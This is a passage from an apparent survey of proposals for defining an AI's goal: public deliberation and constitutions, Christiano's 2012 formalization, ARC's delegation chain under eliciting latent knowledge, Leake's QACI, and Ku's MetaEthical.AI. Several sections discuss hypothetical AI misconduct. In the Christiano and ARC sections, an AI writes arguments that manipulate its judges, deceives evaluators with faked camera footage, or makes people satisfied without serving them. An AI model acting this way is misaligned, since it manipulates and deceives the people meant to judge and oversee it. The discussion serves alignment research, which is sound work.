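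Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if others did not vote their value the wisest. These figures come close to measuring the acceptance condition, which is demanding. About one participant in nine did not feel well represented, and any of them could have blocked the result under a rule of unanimous consent.

Much of the agreement came from how the researchers handled conflict. They treated slogans as a cover for deeper values, assigned different values to different situations, and looked for a third value that both sides thought wiser, which is a blend in Goertzel and Pitt's sense. They left out the remaining conflicts, about 4%. But the participants were agreeing on how a chatbot should speak to a frightened girl, not on whether abortion is wrong or what the law should be. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that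 GPT-4's biases could affect the process, and they had instructed it to make each change in its stories look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

In another line of work, researchers ask the public to write a constitution, a list of principles that developers use to train a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes one such project, which the AI company Anthropic first published in 2023. According to *C3AI* (2025), the team collected guidelines from the public through a voting system, selected some of them based on the votes, rewrote these by hand as principles, and then trained and evaluated a model. Although the guidelines came from the public, four researchers combined them into the constitution.

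Klingefjord and colleagues criticize the statements that came out of the vote, which included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people who vote for the second may have opposite conduct in mind, so a vague text can satisfy an acceptance condition even when people disagree about what the AI should do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority" (*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026), but also says the public's model performed as well as the company's own or better. When *C3AI* appeared, researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

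### Critics and successors

Critics in 2025 mostly questioned the aim of these systems. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that the training data, the target and the aggregation method each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe's objection matters for CBV because a mediator trained to maximize approval learns which wordings people will accept, and people might accept a wording without noticing that it leaves out what they care about most.

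Some people would not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. The participants did not see any AI output, so they might have reacted differently after trying AI facilitation. But it would be a problem for CBV if the people who distrust AI stayed away from deciding its goals.

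Group size is a further difficulty. The Habermas Machine's groups had no more than five members, and its developers warn that a much larger group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest working in levels. With a thousand people, the system would look for common ground at each of a hundred virtual tables of ten, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and then among the ten clusters. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that participants could inspect the statements at every level, but nobody has yet shown that the method works. Eight billion people would need ten levels. If one person in twenty stopped recognizing their own view at each level, only about 60% would still recognize it in the final statement.

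People would also have to keep coming back to read and write as the discussion went on. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediation is still limited by this need for human attention, and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate in people's place. That would remove much of the difference between CBV and CEV, because a program would again have to work out what each person would say. The acceptance condition would still be met only if people read the result themselves and could refuse it.

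## A simulated person who decides the goal: Paul Christiano's 2012 formalization

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI aim at whatever one particular person would decide after reflecting for as long as they liked with an unlimited computer. Coherent blended volition takes a great deal of people's time, but this definition takes none, because the person who deliberates exists only in a formula. Christiano wrote most of the piece as a visitor at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford, and discussed it with readers in a companion post on LessWrong, *Formalizing value extrapolation*.

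### The construction

The definition uses two mathematical objects, H and T. H is a model of one real person's thinking. Given everything the person has seen so far, it returns what they would do next. Christiano would obtain it by searching for a model that explains data from brain scans, which raises difficulties of its own. T is the environment, in effect a terminal connected to a computer with unlimited speed and memory. One can write their exchange as

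yₙ = H(x₁, …, xₙ), xₙ₊₁ = T(y₁, …, yₙ),

where x₁ is the opening screen, the later x's are what the computer displays, and the y's are what the person types. The exchange goes on until the person gives a final answer, and that answer determines the AI's goal.

An unlimited computer cannot be built, but it is easy to define mathematically. Christiano points out that the definition of a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, would be enough, and so would a formal description of Python with unlimited memory. One reader worried that the machine might alter the person to make its explanations easier, or create minds that the person did not want. But the computer in the formula has no aims and only runs what the person types, so the danger comes from what the person chooses to run.

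An ordinary programming mistake could also leave the formula without an answer, because the terminal would hang if the person started a program that never ended. A time limit of, say, a million years per program would protect a beginner, but Christiano wants the person to eventually be able to run programs of any length. A reader suggested keeping the limit and adding an instruction that reports whether a given program would ever finish. No real computer can do this for every program, but a formula can define such an instruction. Adding it would make the formula harder for the AI to reason about.

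Christiano expects the person to begin by making a pleasant place to work. They might then create colleagues by copying themselves, emulating other people, or simulating whole worlds like Earth and finding people there. This community would do the moral philosophy, and it could also study minds very different from its own. Christiano made this last point in reply to a reader who feared that a model of a present-day human would become obsolete once humans changed themselves.

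### One number

In the discussion of his proposal, Christiano said that the simulated program does whatever it likes, "and then outputs a number, which the AI aims to control". The goal is therefore a computation that takes no input and returns a single value. Summaries are often less exact and describe the final answer as a utility function, as does *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post. Christiano's own short summary is also less exact and has the AI adopt whatever values the person decides on.

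Christiano's AI chooses the action with the highest expected value of U, where U is a single unknown number. The formula has no term for the world, whereas an ordinary agent maximizes the expected value of U(w), where w is the world that results from its action.

It may seem that such an AI could not affect its goal, since a computation without input has one fixed value, just as 7 × 8 does. But the simulated people have an unlimited computer, so they can run the AI's own program and see what it does. If A stands for the AI's choice, the result is

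U = G(A),

where G is the simulated people's judgment of that choice. Suppose they would return 0.9 if the AI cured diseases and left people free, 0.5 if it did nothing, and 0 if it hurt anyone. The AI does not know its own choice until it makes it, and in making it the AI also settles what its copy does in the simulation. It should therefore cure diseases. This reasoning requires a decision theory in which an agent counts the effects of its choice on computations that predict it. Readers assumed updateless decision theory, which has this feature. An AI that counted only physical effects would see nothing it could do to raise the number.

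One participant described the arrangement as a trade between the AI and the simulated people. The AI has power over the real world but cares only about a number in a hypothetical one. The simulated people decide that number, and they care about the real world but have no power over it. Each side can give the other what it wants without any contact between them.

Christiano preferred to have the simulated people return a number because this lets them control the AI's behavior in detail. They could, for example, return a high number only if the AI replaced itself with a different kind of agent. The first AI would still maximize something, but its replacement would not have to. This partly answers a complaint in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* that the proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, because that is the easiest ethics to give a computer.

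Another participant doubted that any self-contained formula could include a map of the world, and thought the AI's observations had to be part of its goal. H and T don't include what the AI learns after launch, so the simulated people would have to reconstruct the AI's situation from inside the computation. The ordinary form also has advantages. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano thinks maximizing the expected value of U(w) might be a useful principle for organizing a system, and he leaves open whether scoring actions instead would work as well.

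### A goal that nobody computes

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)". That description picks out exactly one number. Nobody could find it by counting, but mathematicians can still say a lot about it. The prime number theorem, for instance, gives a good estimate of its size.

Something similar would have to hold for U. A participant in the LessWrong discussion explained that an AI whose goal is the output of a certain program does not have to run the program, only reason about its likely output. Developers could therefore give this goal to an AI that started on weak hardware and improved itself. The goal would be exact from the start, and the AI's beliefs about it, which might be very poor at first, would improve over time.

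Another reader called the idea a baroque way to avoid work. He argued that people might as well solve the problem themselves, and compared the plan to building a city on the moon devoted to solving global warming. Christiano's reason for the plan was lack of time. He thought that when a catastrophe threatens, people should concentrate on surviving and delegate as much philosophy as they can to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". A person in the simulation can spend a thousand years on a question while no time passes outside. The reader's objection is stronger if people expect to have decades, because living philosophers can correct one another, while nobody outside can correct the simulated ones.

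Christiano did not recommend building the system. He wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition allowed people to state their objections concretely. He also did not consider the formalization an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. The simple goals that Muehlhauser and Helm gave their genie all fail this test because they obviously end with everyone dead or rewired. The test is easy to pass, though, since a goal that leads to disaster still passes if only a complicated argument would reveal how.

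### Alone with an unlimited computer

Christiano's informal introduction described a person who thinks for a hundred years. One reader imagined a kidnapper who locks a person in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone of cancer. The prisoner might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment might distract the prisoner or change their values, and a promise to end the simulation once they answered would make them afraid to finish.

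Christiano replied that the person would not be a prisoner in this sense, because they could make their surroundings as pleasant as they liked and create company. He conceded that their values might change in other ways. Anyone who found themselves with an infinitely powerful computer would realize they were in a hypothetical situation, and he thought this would change his own views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

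The same reader still objected that building a world from nothing might change a person's character, and that small early decisions could have large effects later. The person might begin innocently by creating an attractive companion and end up stimulating their own pleasure centers, putting off the problem forever. Delay by itself does no harm, since no time passes outside, but a person who never finished would leave the AI with no goal. Another reader thought the task was too hard for one person, who would have to build a productive society of emulated people while keeping both their own values and the society's from drifting.

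These worries are serious because H and T determine exactly one history. If the person would have reached a different conclusion after a different first week, the result would not show it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat such unpredictability as a reason not to act. Christiano's person could do the equivalent by starting many copies of themselves in different conditions and comparing their answers, but they would have to think of this before going wrong.

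The person's conscience also limits what they can do. To find other people by simulating worlds like Earth, they might have to simulate many worlds full of suffering, and one reader argued that no moral person would do it. Nobody in the real world would suffer as long as the simulation remained a formula, but the person inside would see the victims as real. A scrupulous person might therefore deliberate only with copies of themselves, who share their blind spots.

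### When the deliberators watch the AI

The simulated people can see what the AI does when they decide the number, so the AI can influence their decision. In the example above, the AI cured diseases because the simulated people would see it do so and return 0.9. Suppose the AI's plan included an argument so persuasive that anyone who read it would return 1. By the same reasoning, the AI should write the argument and need not cure anyone. A participant in the discussion raised a version of this danger in which the AI gets the person to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. The participant at first thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

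Another participant answered that the AI has no influence over people who do not listen to it. Researchers sometimes discuss keeping an AI in a "box" so that it cannot manipulate the outside world. Here, the simulated people would have to keep the AI out. They should take no input and write their answer without running the AI's program. People with an unlimited computer would have to avoid running dangerous AIs anyway, and this would be one of them.

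Christiano agreed only for the early stages. He thought that once the simulated people were powerful enough, they should let the AI in so that they could control it. He saw no real difference between watching the AI and writing a utility function that refers to it. The other participant maintained that the AI should control the number but never the researchers who define it. Similarly, a student's answers should determine an exam grade, but the student should not be able to bribe the examiner. A third participant interpreted Christiano as treating this separation as a precaution that the researchers could relax once they knew how to predict the AI safely.

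People who write a formula without looking at the AI cannot fall for its arguments, but their formula has to cover every case in advance. Watching the AI lets people judge cases they never expected, though what they see can also mislead them. In Christiano's version, they choose when to start watching and can take as long as they need to prepare, but the AI can foresee that moment and has reason to plan for it from the beginning.

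### Threats from a distance

The simulated people might also predict agents other than the AI. *An argument against indirect normativity*, a LessWrong post from 2013, reports an objection based on threats and adds that Christiano agreed it was serious. The post omits the details because the forum did not allow discussion of the subject. In general terms, an agent elsewhere could resolve to do something terrible unless the simulated people chose a goal that suited it. It would not need to contact them, because people with an unlimited computer could work out that it existed and what it had resolved to do. The agent would gain from the threat only if they would give in.

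Yudkowsky replied that the problem was real but not unique to Christiano's proposal. Blackmail could let a distant attacker take over any AI whose decision theory accounts for predictions, unless its designers had prepared for this. Simpler AIs that consider only physical effects are also vulnerable if they meet agents that can credibly commit in advance. The remedy would be a "no-blackmail equilibrium", a stable pattern of behavior in which making threats brings no benefit. He said nobody yet knew how to describe one and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was working on it.

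A participant with a proposal similar to Christiano's thought the simulated people could protect themselves, because they could see any problem that people notice today and could refuse to bargain until they understood bargaining. He worried more that the AI outside the simulation might lose such a contest and effectively abandon its goal. He also doubted that anyone could distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining. Another participant asked whether people would want an AI to renounce threats entirely if it could save Bob from suffering by blackmailing Alice for a dollar.

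Yudkowsky's reply shows that rivals to Christiano's proposal share the problem, but the simulated people are unusually exposed to it. Their unlimited computing power lets them predict a distant agent in enough detail for its threats to matter, which ordinary people cannot do. However, they can put off making these predictions until they have worked out the theory, provided that they realize they need it. An AI in the real world may have to deal with such agents before it is ready.

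### Worlds that only look good

Unlimited computing power also makes it possible to search every possible future and choose the best. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong argues that such a search would end badly. He first imagines a hostile superintelligence that designs a "siren world", a terrible future that meets all of people's criteria for a good one and draws in anyone who inspects it. He then points out that an unconstrained search will find such futures without a designer, if they are possible at all. Armstrong describes the search in Christiano's proposal as something like this, and says that it inspired the idea.

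Some invented numbers show why the size of the search matters. Suppose that one possible future in 10³⁰ is truly good, that the simulated people always recognize it, and that a bad future fools them only once in 10¹² times. If they search all possible futures, the bad ones that fool them will outnumber the good ones by about 10¹⁸ to 1. If they instead consider only a thousand plans that sensible people drew up, a hundred of them good, then with the same error rate the chance that any bad plan fools them is about one in a billion.

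The construction doesn't force the simulated people to search this way. They could consider a few plans or improve the world in small steps. But the AI outside also searches, looking for the action that will earn the highest number, and a very capable AI will find actions that exploit errors in their judgment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a related point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If the simulated person settles on a utility function that is only approximately right, an AI that maximizes it may produce a very different world than it would by maximizing the right one. The post considers whether the right function might stand out so clearly that any careful thinker would find it, and concludes that this is too uncertain to stake the future on.

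Because U is a number, the simulated people could choose to return a high value only if the AI stopped maximizing or chose among a limited set of cautious plans. That would meet Armstrong's objection if they understood it before they wrote their answer, so a person who had read about siren worlds would probably be a better choice for H.

### The objections to CEV

Christiano's construction needs only one person to reach a conclusion, so humanity does not have to agree. Christiano would let that person reflect until their conclusion had probably settled. But someone else might settle on a different answer. CEV would treat that disagreement as a reason not to act, whereas Christiano's AI avoids the problem of convergence by following the one person without consulting anyone else.

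Christiano's formalization leaves fewer choices to the designers than CEV does, because the simulated person decides how to reflect, in what order and for how long. The remaining choices still matter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every simplification in the brain model is also an ethical decision. Hunger makes people less generous and less able to think, so a designer might leave it out. Yet being able to suffer from hunger may be part of why people care about others who are hungry. The blog's author also thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, and it is unclear whether a model should include a body that can do either. Small differences like these could grow over hundreds of simulated years.

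Rosati's objection, that a person may reject what an idealized self would want, is at least as hard to answer here as it is for CEV. In CEV, the AI changes a model of Fred according to rules that Yudkowsky chose. Christiano's person makes their own changes for their own reasons, so the result is more plausibly that person's considered view. But after a thousand years in a society of copies, the result may be at what Yudkowsky called long distance, meaning that the actual person could not even understand it, and everyone else would have to live by a stranger's conclusions.

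Christiano's construction is clearly more precise than coherent extrapolated volition. It replaces phrases like "know more" with a person, a computer and the instruction to go ahead, and at least the computer has an exact definition. It is still difficult to pick out the person with a formula and to give an AI useful beliefs about what that person would conclude.

The proposal is weakest on the question of whose values count. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls the simulated person a "philosopher-sovereign" and predicts that choosing one would be extremely controversial. The post favors CEV, which seems more democratic. Simulating many people and looking for a consensus would help but, as the post notes, would start to turn the proposal into CEV. The simulated person could also decide to consult everyone, or even adopt CEV, but nobody could make them do so. Whoever selects Christiano's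 person has much the same power that Yudkowsky refused to give CEV's programmers.

The real person might also not be the one who benefits. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that if people's true values are largely selfish, the simulated people would eventually realize this and direct the AI to value them instead of the biological humans outside. The simulated person remembers being the original and cares about "me", but the word now refers to someone in the simulation. The AI might then use its resources to actually run the simulation and give its inhabitants what they want. The reader thought CEV and similar approaches would also have trouble with selfish values, but in CEV other people's objections would count against such an outcome.

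## Later constructions: delegated judgment and a counterfactual question

The person in Christiano's 2012 formula reflects for as long as they like with an unlimited computer. Two later proposals also let a person's judgment determine the AI's goal, but they keep that person in ordinary surroundings. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano then worked, described one of them in an appendix to its December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In that proposal, people hand judgment to slightly later versions of themselves, day after day, and the last versions judge what the AI should do. The other proposal, Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), derives the goal from what somebody would have written if they had received a different question.

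### Choosing who decides tomorrow

ARC's report is mostly about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to tell the truth about what it knows. In the running example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. It may know that a thief will take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. If people train the AI by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to answer as a person fooled by the video would.

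The appendix assumes a solution to ELK for plain questions, meaning ones that people already understand and that have a clear answer. How good an action's consequences would be is not a plain question, because the answer may depend on ideas nobody has yet, such as what would make an alien form of life matter morally. ARC therefore starts from a question a person can answer: which of the people I might be tomorrow would I most trust to decide for me?

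Suppose the AI is considering whether to lock the door tonight. It predicts how the person will be tomorrow in each case. The person asks about both versions, learns that the one behind the unlocked door missed a meal, and prefers the other. That preferred version, H₁, then chooses among all the futures the AI is considering, and the process repeats:

H₁ = the person I would most like to decide for me,

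H₂ = the person H₁ would most like to decide for them,

and so on up to H_limit, the last person in the chain. The AI takes the action that it predicts H_limit would like best. Only the first choice belongs to the person who is there now, and the AI predicts the rest.

People would normally choose a near-future self, because they trust people who resemble them, but they could choose someone wiser or even a machine. Each delegate looks only a day or so ahead. After enough steps, the delegates may have learned what they need to judge the far future. In a fuller version, every delegate would both choose a successor and judge how the world is going.

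A predicted person can look well for bad reasons. The camera might show a film, an actor playing the person, or the real person with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. The AI has to be honest in these cases, but it need not explain how they work. ARC would accept "it just happened by chance", as long as the AI does not confirm the ordinary explanation that the person looks well because they ate and slept. ARC would also let the AI ignore influences that people treat as noise. If Bob names 7 when asked for a random number, "randomness" is an acceptable explanation even if a tiny machine nudged him. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers the capital of France, it is false to say that he answers "Paris" because he learned it in school.

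### Why Christiano changed the definition

When a reader asked what was wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano gave several reasons. An AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser worry was that the hypothetical people lived so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or simply different ones. He also wanted a definition built from answers that a realistic solution to ELK could provide, and those answers probably don't include facts about enormous computations.

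In the new version, the people live in the real world under their AI's protection. Ideally, none of them would ever have reason to think they were among the hypothetical people who decide the AI's goal. This version is less precise. ARC offered it to show that plain questions might be enough, and did not claim that the definition was exact or even necessarily desirable.

The AI needs to know very little about what people in the distant future will want. It keeps people safe, gains influence that they could use for almost any purpose, and waits for them to decide. A hostile AI would have to plan through a similar series of steps, because it would gather resources for later copies of itself, which would use them to gather more. ARC hopes that an equally capable helpful AI could do the same planning, and that it would only also need to learn what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

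This approach assumes that an AI can easily keep people safe and fairly happy while carrying out complicated plans. Otherwise, an AI that neglected this would gain influence faster. It also assumes that people will be content with an AI that mostly does the basics, by present moral standards, until they have worked out what they want. Finally, both the people and the AI must be able to reason about their situation at least as well as ARC's report does.

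The reader doubted that the AI could make the predictions, because delegates choosing other delegates might lead to futures that the AI thinks very unlikely, and an AI that seeks power has no need to understand those. Christiano replied that he would delegate to people very similar to those who will actually exist, and that the AI would reason about them abstractly, without predicting any of their statements in detail. Abstract reasoning may well be enough to conclude that future people will not want to be powerless. It helps less in choosing between two actions that both leave people safe and influential.

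### Errors along the chain

Each delegate can make a small mistake in choosing the next, and the mistakes can build up. Suppose each day brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lasting wrong turn that nobody notices. The chance of avoiding one is about 69% over ten years but less than 3% over a century. ARC accepts this risk as essentially inevitable, because people without AI also shape who they become through daily choices, and people can be just as cautious when choosing delegates.

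That comparison is fair about the risk of drift, but it doesn't help anyone detect drift. Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan in an interview that people who have gone down a bad path are "by construction" happy with where they are. H_limit's approval is therefore poor evidence that the chain went well.

A clever opponent could also cause the drift. ARC imagines a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips and chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, that person decides to devote their life to paperclips. At no point could they have noticed anything wrong, and an honest answer to a plain question would not reveal the manipulation. ARC proposes comparing many possible versions of the person. Before watching, the person would have been indifferent between a large number of advertisements, and almost all the versions who watched a different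 one think the paperclips are a bad idea. The AI should then give little weight to the version who watched the marketer's choice.

ARC itself gives a case where this goes wrong. Suppose people slowly go mad in any air except the kind they evolved to breathe. Normal air is rare among all possible mixtures of gases, so the comparison would treat sanity as the unusual result. ARC would correct this by favoring the conditions most like those to which humans are adapted. A rare conversation that teaches someone something true poses a similar problem, but the correction helps less there, because an unusually good teacher may be as far from normal human experience as an unusually good marketer.

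The AI might also find it easier to make future people satisfied than to serve them. ARC would therefore have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI cannot raise a future's score by manipulating the people in it. Christiano pointed out that people who realize something in their past was bad might not report it, because the AI would then steer toward another future and they would never exist. He said it was not clear how to handle this weakness in the definition, though he thought other ways of defining values had worse versions of it.

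### QACI: one call

Leake's proposal needs only one session with one person, and it happens before the AI starts to pursue any goal. A computer generates a large file of random data, the "question", and sends it to the person. The person spends a day on it and sends back a file, the "answer". Then the AI starts, with a goal that refers to the session. Write

A(q′) = the file the person would have sent back if the question had been q′.

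A call is one use of this function. To work out A(q′), the formula takes the world in which the session occurred, replaces the random file with q′, lets events run for a day, and reads off whatever the person sends. Finding the files in a mathematical model of the whole world is itself a difficult problem.

The AI learns nothing about values from the real answer, because the real question was noise. The session exists so that the formula can refer to a definite person, room and day. As in Christiano's construction, the AI could start from a rough guess at the answer. The AI cannot influence the real session, because the person finished before the AI started. Leake allows for one exception, influence through predictions rather than physical causes, which is the kind that worried readers of Christiano's 2012 proposal.

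### QACI: a chain of calls

Nobody can settle the values of a powerful AI in a day, so Leake feeds each answer into another call. The chain ends when an answer begins with an agreed phrase that signals the work is finished and then gives the goal in mathematical form. A chain of three calls might go like this.

| Call | What the person reads | What they do that day | What they send on |
|---|---|---|---|
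| 1 | A request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions | Decides that the task is too big for a day and divides it up | A plan and a list of open questions |
| 2 | The plan and the list | Answers one question, finds a mistake in the plan, writes a program to organize the notes | A corrected plan, the answer and the program |
| 3 | Everything from call 2 | Runs the program, checks the argument, writes the scoring rule | The agreed phrase and the rule |

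Only the file passes from one call to the next. The person in call 3 has no memory of calls 1 and 2, because each call starts with the same person on the same morning, with a different file on the screen. A real chain would need far more than three calls, but the person would never grow old, lonely or bored, as Christiano's deliberator might over a thousand years. They would also never learn more than they could from the notes in a day. A musician could not become good at mathematics this way, however many calls the chain had. They could write or collect software that made up for some of this, and pass it on to every later call.

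Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, wrote the scheme out as mathematics. Their formula makes just one call, with the text "return a good scoring of actions", and treats the reply as a mathematical expression. The expression can itself make further calls, so the person decides how the chain runs. The result is a rule u that gives each available action a a number between 0 and 1. Since the formula cannot be sure which world contains the session, or exactly what the person would have written, it combines the rules from many hypotheses, roughly as

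Score(a) = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + …,

where each p is the weight of a hypothesis. Leake and Persson were unsure about simple averaging. They considered a bargaining method instead, to make it harder for one scoring rule to get its way by threatening the others.

Leake suggested that, instead of a single chain of calls, there could be fifty separate chains that start from different prompts, with a final call to compare their results. Suppose that each call has a 1% chance of losing something essential. A chain of 100 calls then has only a 37% chance of losing nothing essential, but 50 chains would produce about 18 intact results, and the person in the final call could look for what they had in common. This helps with accidental losses but not with a blind spot, which the same person would have in every chain. Leake also proposed using several people, which would help with blind spots.

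In *humans reflecting on hrh*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor described a loop in which each round of reflection returns an improved goal and an improved procedure for the next round. Another warned against assuming that the result should be a utility function, since people might think of something better on reflection. QACI leaves some room for that because its output scores actions rather than whole worlds.

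### Reading a message that should have been noise

A person in one of the hypothetical sessions would soon realize that something was odd, because the screen would show a sentence instead of the random data they expected. The opening request has 32 characters, or 256 bits in the usual encoding, so a random file would begin with it about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. Anyone who knew the plan would conclude that they existed only in the AI's reasoning. In 2021, Christiano wanted to rule out this situation.

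The person might panic, stop caring, or try to persuade the AI to look after them instead of the real world. QACI's one-day session gives some protection, and the project can also choose someone who has thought about the situation and resolved to do the work anyway. But that person can't rehearse actually knowing that they are in the hypothetical case.

Another worry is that the AI might create and discard large numbers of conscious people if it simulated these sessions in great detail. Leake thinks an AI with a good goal would deal with this, since it would count harm in its own computations like harm anywhere else. But the AI might have to run many of the simulations, and so do the harm, before it knew what its goal was.

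### What if the question had been different?

People imagine a counterfactual by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone, but a formula has to state what "the rest" is. Leake and Persson use one program that splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and a second that combines everything else with a different file. They require the pair to work for every possible file of the same length. They give more weight to short, fast programs, and to altered worlds that share most of their past with the real one.

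According to an early post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, such a split would return garbage in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that the splits that work produce a signal strong enough to stand out from the noise.

Even a sensible split leaves awkward cases. Suppose the computer also keeps a log of the file. If the formula changes the file but not the log, the person might discover the contradiction and spend the day investigating it. If it changes the log too, it has to identify every place where the file left a trace. Random data helps because almost nothing else in the world depends on it. A project could also delete other copies before the session.

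ARC's definition needs counterfactuals that are harder to specify. To spot the paperclip advertisement, the AI must imagine the ad's maker, another intelligent agent, making a different decision. ARC thought this might remain an open problem even after someone solved ELK.

### Trusting one person's day

*the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, from Orthogonal, the research organization where Leake and Persson worked, includes a group of posts on QACI as a way to carry out CEV. But QACI extrapolates only the people who take part in the session. One reader asked whether Mao Zedong caused disasters because he had the wrong values or because he reasoned badly from the right ones, and how QACI would deal with either case.

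A defender was 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on the same values if they were rational enough. If not, the defender thought, it would help that the likely participants were alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The reader replied that people could have said the same of Sam Bankman-Fried before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. The reader also distrusted their own judgment, because a person given control of the universe may not value what they valued in normal life. They preferred to design a social process that most people could justifiably trust and point the AI at that. QACI is as vulnerable to this problem as Christiano's 2012 proposal.

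Another reader asked for a plan that could start with modest systems and gradually become more powerful, so that avoiding catastrophe would not depend on superintelligence. A member of Orthogonal answered that the plan allows this because it now scores actions instead of whole worlds. A weak AI could output readable advice on how to get through the dangerous period. Its mistakes would do less harm, but it may also guess badly about what the person would have written.

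Orthogonal wanted a goal made entirely of mathematics because an AI's concepts may change as it learns, and a goal stated in those concepts would change with them. A critic answered that the meaning of mathematics could drift too, since people still disagree about its foundations. This is a weak objection to QACI because those disagreements rarely affect what a particular program outputs. A more practical objection is that the formula is hard to check, since a formal goal gives people something exact to criticize only if enough of them can read it. Readers complained that Leake and Persson's post was heavy on mathematics and light on explanation, and one saw no purpose in its use of cryptographic signatures. Another made flash cards to help people follow it.

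### What became of the two programs

ARC had hoped to return to its definition in much more detail, but it seems not to have published a fuller version. It concentrated instead on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that the definition assumes is solved, and held a contest for methods in early 2022. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, and that most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered.

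Work on ELK continued elsewhere, and in June 2026 Ward, Rapoport and colleagues formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, its aims and the world affect one another. ARC had not expected anyone to find a formal definition before finding a solution. A definition makes proposed solutions easier to test, but ARC's chain of delegates needs a working solution.

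The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also still needs a goal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account of its plans, lists "something to align to" among the ingredients. This would be a well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores an AI's outputs or perhaps states of the world. QACI's final score has the same form. An optional ingredient is a tool for telling whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", which is the same question the diamond example raised.

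Orthogonal does not appear to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 whether it was still working on QACI. Its plan had two parts: a formal goal, for which QACI was the best candidate, and an AI that accepts such a goal and acts on it. The second part is also missing. Developers train today's leading systems on examples and feedback, and cannot be confident that a system given a formula would pursue it.

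## Computing values from the brain's own decision procedure: June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, designed MetaEthical.AI to derive an AI's goal from the structure of human brains. The AI would find the procedure by which a brain decides what to value and calculate where that procedure would lead if it ran well. Christiano and Leake instead define the goal by what a whole person would conclude in a hypothetical setting. Ku released the design as an open-source program in 2019 and introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. She calls it "AIXI for Friendliness", after AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run.

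### A moral theory written as code

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true. The LessWrong post *What is Metaethics?* distinguishes it from applied ethics, which covers questions such as whether abortion is right, and normative ethics, which covers the principles for answering them. Some writers use the word more broadly. For example, *Is Metaethics Unnecessary Given Intent-Aligned AI?* defines it as the problem of how to decide on a correct ethical system, and counts CEV as one attempt at a solution.

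Ku shares Yudkowsky's worry that any list of moral principles would leave out something important, so she thinks it more promising to give an AI a theory of what makes values correct. Unlike CEV, her design depends on a particular moral theory, in which what people should do follows from the standards they already use to decide what to value. The program calculates the AI's goal from those standards.

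Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory, because code leaves less room for vagueness than prose. Early on, parts she expected to define easily often turned out to need more philosophical work. Later, the gaps were only technical, and eventually she stopped finding them.

Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete, low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. She imagines an oracle that supplies the model, though she thinks detailed brain emulations would probably be enough. These assumptions are meant to leave only the engineering problem of approximating a goal that the theory has already defined.

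### Finding the decision algorithm

In the AI's model, a brain is a physical system whose states follow one another according to causal rules. The program looks for a decision algorithm that describes the same system in terms of beliefs and preferences. The two descriptions have to match. If N(s) is the brain state that follows s, D is the corresponding step of the algorithm, and f translates brain states into states of the algorithm, then

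f(N(s)) = D(f(s)).

In other words, letting the brain run and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. A pocket calculator meets this condition for addition. Letting its circuits run and then reading the display gives the same answer as reading the numbers first and adding them on paper.

A match alone proves little, because if f translated every brain state into the same state, the two routes would always agree and the algorithm would explain nothing. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku's 2019 outline of the program, therefore adds requirements. The algorithm should compress the brain's workings into a much shorter description and explain as much as possible. Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability, and its choices should serve its preferences.

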